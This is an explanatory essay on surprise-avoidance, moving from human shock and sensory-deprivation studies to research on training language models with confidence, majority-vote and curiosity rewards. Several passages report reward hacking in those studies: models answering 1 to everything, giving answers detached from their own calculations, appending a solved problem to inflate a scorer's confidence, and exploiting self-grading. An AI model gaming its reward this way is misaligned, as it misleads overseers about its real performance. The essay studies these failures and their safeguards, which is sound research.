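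The dark-room objection is that a creature that avoids surprise would have no reason to leave a quiet room. *Just think* (2014), by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, describes 11 studies, most of which left people alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In the best-known one, 55 students felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay part of an imaginary five dollars to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone and was told to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could press a button to receive the shock again.

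*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) gives the results for all 55 students. The original analysis focused on the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock.

| | All 55 students | The 42 who would pay to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Gave themselves at least one shock | 25 (45%) | 18 (43%) |
| Share of men who did | 71% | 67% |
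| Share of women who did | 26% | 25% |

Most people who shocked themselves did so once or twice, but one person did it 119 times and another 190. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people preferred shocks to being alone with their thoughts.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. They pointed out that 57% of the 42 students never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. The students had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant, at 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 was neutral. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock or interested in its effects, four mentioned boredom, and none reported unpleasant thoughts.

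Nelson (2014), in *Maybe people actually enjoy being alone with their thoughts*, reported that across nine of the other studies, 69.6% of 663 people said their time alone was at least somewhat enjoyable.

In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied that curiosity was an odd explanation, since everyone had already felt the shock. They also doubted that people can report their own motives accurately. In their other studies, between 32% and 54% of participants admitted breaking the rules by doing something else, such as using a phone, but preferring a phone to one's thoughts doesn't mean the thoughts are unpleasant.

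Eder and colleagues then ran four experiments with 254 people, adjusting the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first, four buttons gave a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried every button. If they had only wanted a distraction from thinking, they should have preferred the weakest shock. In another experiment, one button gave no shock, yet 30 of 34 people chose to receive some. The last experiment lasted six minutes, and 54 of 91 people shocked themselves. Prompts for pleasant or unpleasant thoughts made no clear difference.

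Eder and colleagues think curiosity is the most likely motive, but their evidence is mixed. When people tried every button beforehand, the share who later shocked themselves fell from 88.6% to 79.7%, as curiosity would predict. The researchers report a p-value of 0.026, but they seem to have treated the first percentage as exact. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value to roughly 0.1. The median number of shocks rose from 10 to 22, even though people already knew what each button did. In the two experiments that recorded timing, however, people pressed most in the first few minutes, which fits fading curiosity or hedonic adaptation better than growing boredom.

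The shocks don't clearly show whether people seek or avoid surprise, because someone who presses a button that gives a familiar shock knows what is coming and might press it even if they disliked surprise. The random button is a better test, and people did not press it noticeably more than the others. A bare room is also less monotonous than a dark room, since people can think about holidays and weekend plans. Friston replies that people leave because they expect change. Unless someone measures the students' expectations separately, this explanation fits both those who pressed the button and those who didn't.

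### Days without patterns

In the 1950s, the psychologists William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott, who worked with Donald Hebb at McGill University, created something closer to a dark room. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs limited their sense of touch. The students got up for meals and to use the toilet, and they could leave the experiment at any time. Despite the good pay, few stayed longer than two or three days. The setup resembles Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, which meets every bodily need but which they doubted anyone would stay in. However, the students may have left because of the discomfort and confinement as well as the monotony. Many also began to hallucinate, so their experience became much less predictable than the room.

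## Language models rewarded for confidence or surprise

In 2025, several research groups trained language models on maths problems without giving them the answers. They rewarded the models for being confident in what they wrote, or for giving the same answer on repeated attempts at a problem. At first the models improved about as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Many then got worse, and one ended up answering 1 to every problem. Other researchers rewarded language models for surprise, either at their own reasoning or at the results of scientific analyses.

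### Entropy in the choice of a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The entropy of that choice, H, is the average surprisal of the token it picks. If the vocabulary had only four tokens and the model rated them equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. If it gave one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.24 bits. The models in these studies have far larger vocabularies. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 150,000 tokens, so its entropy can reach about 17 bits per token.

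SMiRL's agent had to tidy a Tetris board to make its observations predictable. A language model produces the text it predicts, so it can lower its entropy just by writing different text.

### Four rewards for being sure

The main studies used four rewards. V is the size of the vocabulary.

| Reward | What the model earns for an answer |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average of log₂(1/(V × p)) over all tokens in the vocabulary and all steps |
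| Token-level entropy | Minus the sum of H over all steps |
| Trajectory-level entropy | log₂ of the probability of the whole answer |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the model's attempts, otherwise 0 |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the reward in a method called Intuitor. Self-certainty and entropy can rank models' confidence differently, because self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability a model gives to unlikely tokens. In the four-token example, the model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 has a self-certainty of 2.99 bits. A model that splits nearly all its probability evenly between two tokens, and gives the other two only 0.0001 each, scores 5.14 bits, although its entropy is four times as high. In training, the measures tend to move together. Zhang,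 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove under simplifying assumptions that rewarding self-certainty or either kind of entropy lowers the entropy of the model's output.

For each of 7,500 maths problems, the Intuitor model wrote seven solutions. Training then made solutions that scored above the average for their group more likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on two maths tests and two programming tests.

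| Training reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than correct answers in maths and much better in programming, which the model had not practised.

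In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models for low entropy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths tests rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with the token-level reward and to 41.6% with the trajectory-level reward. Two standard methods that use correct answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%. But the researchers stopped each run early based on validation results, so the scores don't show the effect of further training.

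The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 40.6% on competition maths before training, 41.0% after training on token-level entropy, and 52.0% after training on correct answers. On another maths test, the entropy reward lowered its score from 22.4% to 19.1%. Lowering entropy also barely changed how accurately a Qwen model predicted which statements a particular person would agree with (from 65.9% to 66.0%). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works only where a model's confidence already correlates with correctness.

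### What the early gains consist of

Much of the early improvement may come from the model learning to format its answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 500 competition problems during training. Before training, it got 291 right but gave 31 of those answers in the wrong format, so it scored 260. After 20 steps, it got 289 right, all but one in the right format, and scored 288.

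After 40 steps the score was back to 261. The researchers report 235 right answers at that point, but their breakdown by format adds up to 261, so they seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. By either count, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

They attribute the rise and fall to words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders. A model usually has high entropy when it writes these words, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third in 80 steps. At first this helps, because the model no longer rambles until it runs out of space. Later the model commits to its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

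Other evidence suggests that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps, which is hardly enough to teach a model mathematics. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data they had cleared of test questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

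### The answer is always 1

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that agreed with the most common answer earned 1. At its peak, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems had roughly doubled. On two of three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers.

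On the third set, about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated words and the final answer 1. Because all its attempts agreed, it earned the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could still do the science, but it had learned to give a final answer that didn't depend on its calculations.

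Intuitor's model learned another way to raise its measured confidence. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The scorer assigned very high confidence to that text, which raised the average confidence of the whole answer. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

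Other failures follow from how a reward treats length. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer is about 194 times as probable as a 100-token one. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but it lets a model raise its reward by adding predictable text. A model that follows 100 tokens of probability 0.9 with 100 repetitive tokens of probability 0.99 cuts its average surprisal from 0.15 to 0.08 bits. The two entropy rewards were averaged in this way, and under them the model filled its answers with repetition.

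Self-certainty and majority vote lasted longest in that comparison, but even the most stable settings found for majority vote led to a collapse after about 1,000 steps. Nearly every setting tried for the five rewards eventually made the model worse. These groups trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest models.

### Why agreement grows and accuracy falls

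He and colleagues give a mathematical account of majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem, and let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round. If each round of training ran until it had nothing more to gain, then

new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose e^(1/β) is 2 and the most common answer starts with a probability of 40%. Its probability rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in the first three rounds, and to 99.9% after ten. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but in the same direction. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

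An experiment by He et al. fits this account. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

But the formula can't explain the whole collapse. If a model's most common answer to each problem is right 60% of the time, training it to always give that answer should bring accuracy to 60% and keep it there. That is usually an improvement, because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. The proof assumes that each problem's most common answer stays the same throughout training. That assumption fails when a model ends up answering 1 to everything, presumably because all the problems share one network and training on some of them changes the answers to others.

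This spillover can also help. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which its most confident answer was mostly wrong. The model continued to get those problems wrong, but it began to solve two others it had previously got wrong.

### A dark room made of words

The model that always answers 1 resembles a creature that stays in a dark room. It can be most certain of what comes next by giving the same answer to every question. SMiRL's agent stood still in a calm maze for the same reason. A language model doesn't need to find a calm place, because it can make its own output repetitive even when the questions vary.

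The resemblance is weaker at the start of training. Becoming more certain helps a trained model at first, because it has already learned enough for its confidence to track correctness, whereas standing in a dark room never helps a creature find food. A model that solved every problem perfectly would earn the full majority-vote reward, but so would one that always gave the same fixed answer, so the model ends up doing whichever is easier to learn. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that harder problems make the fixed answer relatively easier to learn, which would explain why their model collapsed sooner on the hardest set.

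A language model can end up in a version of the dark room where only its final answers are predictable. A reward based on majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it does not penalise random text before it, and in Shafayat and colleagues' model that text became almost random. A reward for low entropy would have penalised the random words, but it leads to repetition.

### Keeping the model honest

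Training on few problems can prevent the collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more always led to one. Even when the model's majority answers to 32 problems were almost all wrong, training on those answers improved its results on other tests. They think that a small set changes the model only locally. Shafayat and colleagues add that the training signal disappears once all attempts at a problem agree, because each attempt is scored against the average and none exceeds it. Learning therefore stops once the model answers every problem in a small set consistently, while a large set keeps supplying new problems on which agreement can still rise.

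Choosing easy problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of the large set, it showed no collapse in three passes. They could pick these problems without knowing any correct answers, by measuring how often the model gave the same answer when it tried a problem repeatedly.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the source of the reward should stay fixed during training. Shafayat and colleagues stabilized training by taking the original model's majority answers once, before training. Zhao and colleagues found that using the original model as a scorer led to cheating, and that updating the scorer along with the model prevented it. The results probably differ because stored answers stay the same whatever the model writes, while a fixed scorer evaluates new text each time, so the model can find text that it overrates. Updating the scorer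 may only delay the problem, since Zhang and colleagues also saw accuracy decline with an updated self-certainty reward.

Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without any training. As the model writes, their program concentrates the next-token probabilities on fewer tokens, stopping once the entropy reaches a set minimum. The model's parameters don't change, so one answer can't affect the next. On a hard test of scientific programming, this raised the share of complete problems solved by Qwen2.5-32B from 4.6% to 10.7%.

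A model can also be asked to grade its own work. Africa and Ting's models gave their own news summaries undeservedly high grades. He and colleagues had better results with a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After about 200 steps, the grades became less accurate as the model tried to exploit its own checking, but they recovered while the number of correct solutions kept rising. Arithmetic is much easier to check than a summary, which probably matters more than who does the grading. He and colleagues expect outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof, to work better because they don't get worse as the model changes.

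According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), newer methods try to catch the problem as it develops. One of them, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, though the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

A short training run that ends in collapse can help developers choose which model to train further. He et al. trained seven models with settings that speed up the collapse, and the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

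### Paying a model to surprise itself

A model that becomes too certain stops trying new approaches, even when it trains on correct answers. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, adds a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

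The researchers warn that such a bonus could reward improbable nonsense, so they limit it:

bonus = the smaller of α × perplexity bonus and |task reward| / κ

The designer sets α and κ. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and κ is 2. An unusual right answer can then earn up to 0.5 extra, while a wrong answer earns nothing however strange it is. This removes the incentive to produce pure noise, but a model could still add gibberish to a right answer to collect the full bonus. The random words in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment show that a model can learn to combine gibberish with a chosen answer.

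Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model rewarded only for raising its entropy improved at first and later collapsed, as can happen when a model is rewarded for lowering it. If opposite rewards can both help briefly, an early gain is weak evidence that a reward is good.

Some systems use both drives. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, one model writes problems and another solves them. The writer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and the solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The writer could ask the solver to predict a coin toss, which has no right answer. But the solver's reward would soon teach it to say "heads" every time, and the writer would no longer be rewarded for the question. The writer would then need a new source of uncertainty, much as the Explore policy did when its partner learned to reach a dark room.

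Another approach, RLP, has the model predict the next token of an existing text, so the model can't choose what to predict. The model reasons before each prediction, and its reward is the information that the reasoning adds to the prediction. Saying the same thing every time would earn no reward, because it wouldn't help predict the text.

### Searching data for surprises

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for surprises in scientific data. A language model proposes a hypothesis, the system tests it on a dataset, and the reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the result shifts the model's belief. If the model was 50% sure of a hypothesis and becomes 90% sure, the information gain is 0.53 bits. If it was 90% sure and drops to 10%, the gain is 2.54 bits. The reward is therefore largest when a result overturns a confident expectation.

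*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that searches for findings that surprise a language model. On 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, it produced 5% to 29% more such findings than competing methods did with the same budget. This is encouraging but unremarkable, since the system was searching for them. Experts in the relevant fields also found two-thirds of its discoveries surprising, which is better evidence.

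However, a faulty analysis can easily surprise an expert, so surprise does not show that a result is right. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a true hypothesis. A sound test raises that probability to 98%, which earns a reward of 0.07 bits. Suppose also that 5% of tests contain a mistake that reverses the result, and that the model updates on the false result, lowering the probability to 10%. Each mistake earns 2.54 bits, so mistakes would account for almost two-thirds of the total reward.

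Faulty analyses could therefore act as a noisy TV. Ideal agents that seek information gain ignore noise only because they model it as noise. A model that accounted for the 5% error rate would lower its belief to 32% after a reversed result, instead of 10%, and its reward would be 1.40 bits, still far more than for a sound test of a true hypothesis. Unlike the TV in the maze, the same faulty test wouldn't surprise the model again if repeated. But the model could keep making mistakes on new hypotheses, and a search that returns to areas where it has found surprises could concentrate on the data it is worst at analysing.

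One safeguard would be to reward only results that a second, independent analysis confirms. If each analysis had a 5% chance of error, both would be wrong in one case in 400, and mistakes would account for about 9% of the reward. The protection would be weaker if the same language model wrote both analyses, since it might make the same mistake twice.
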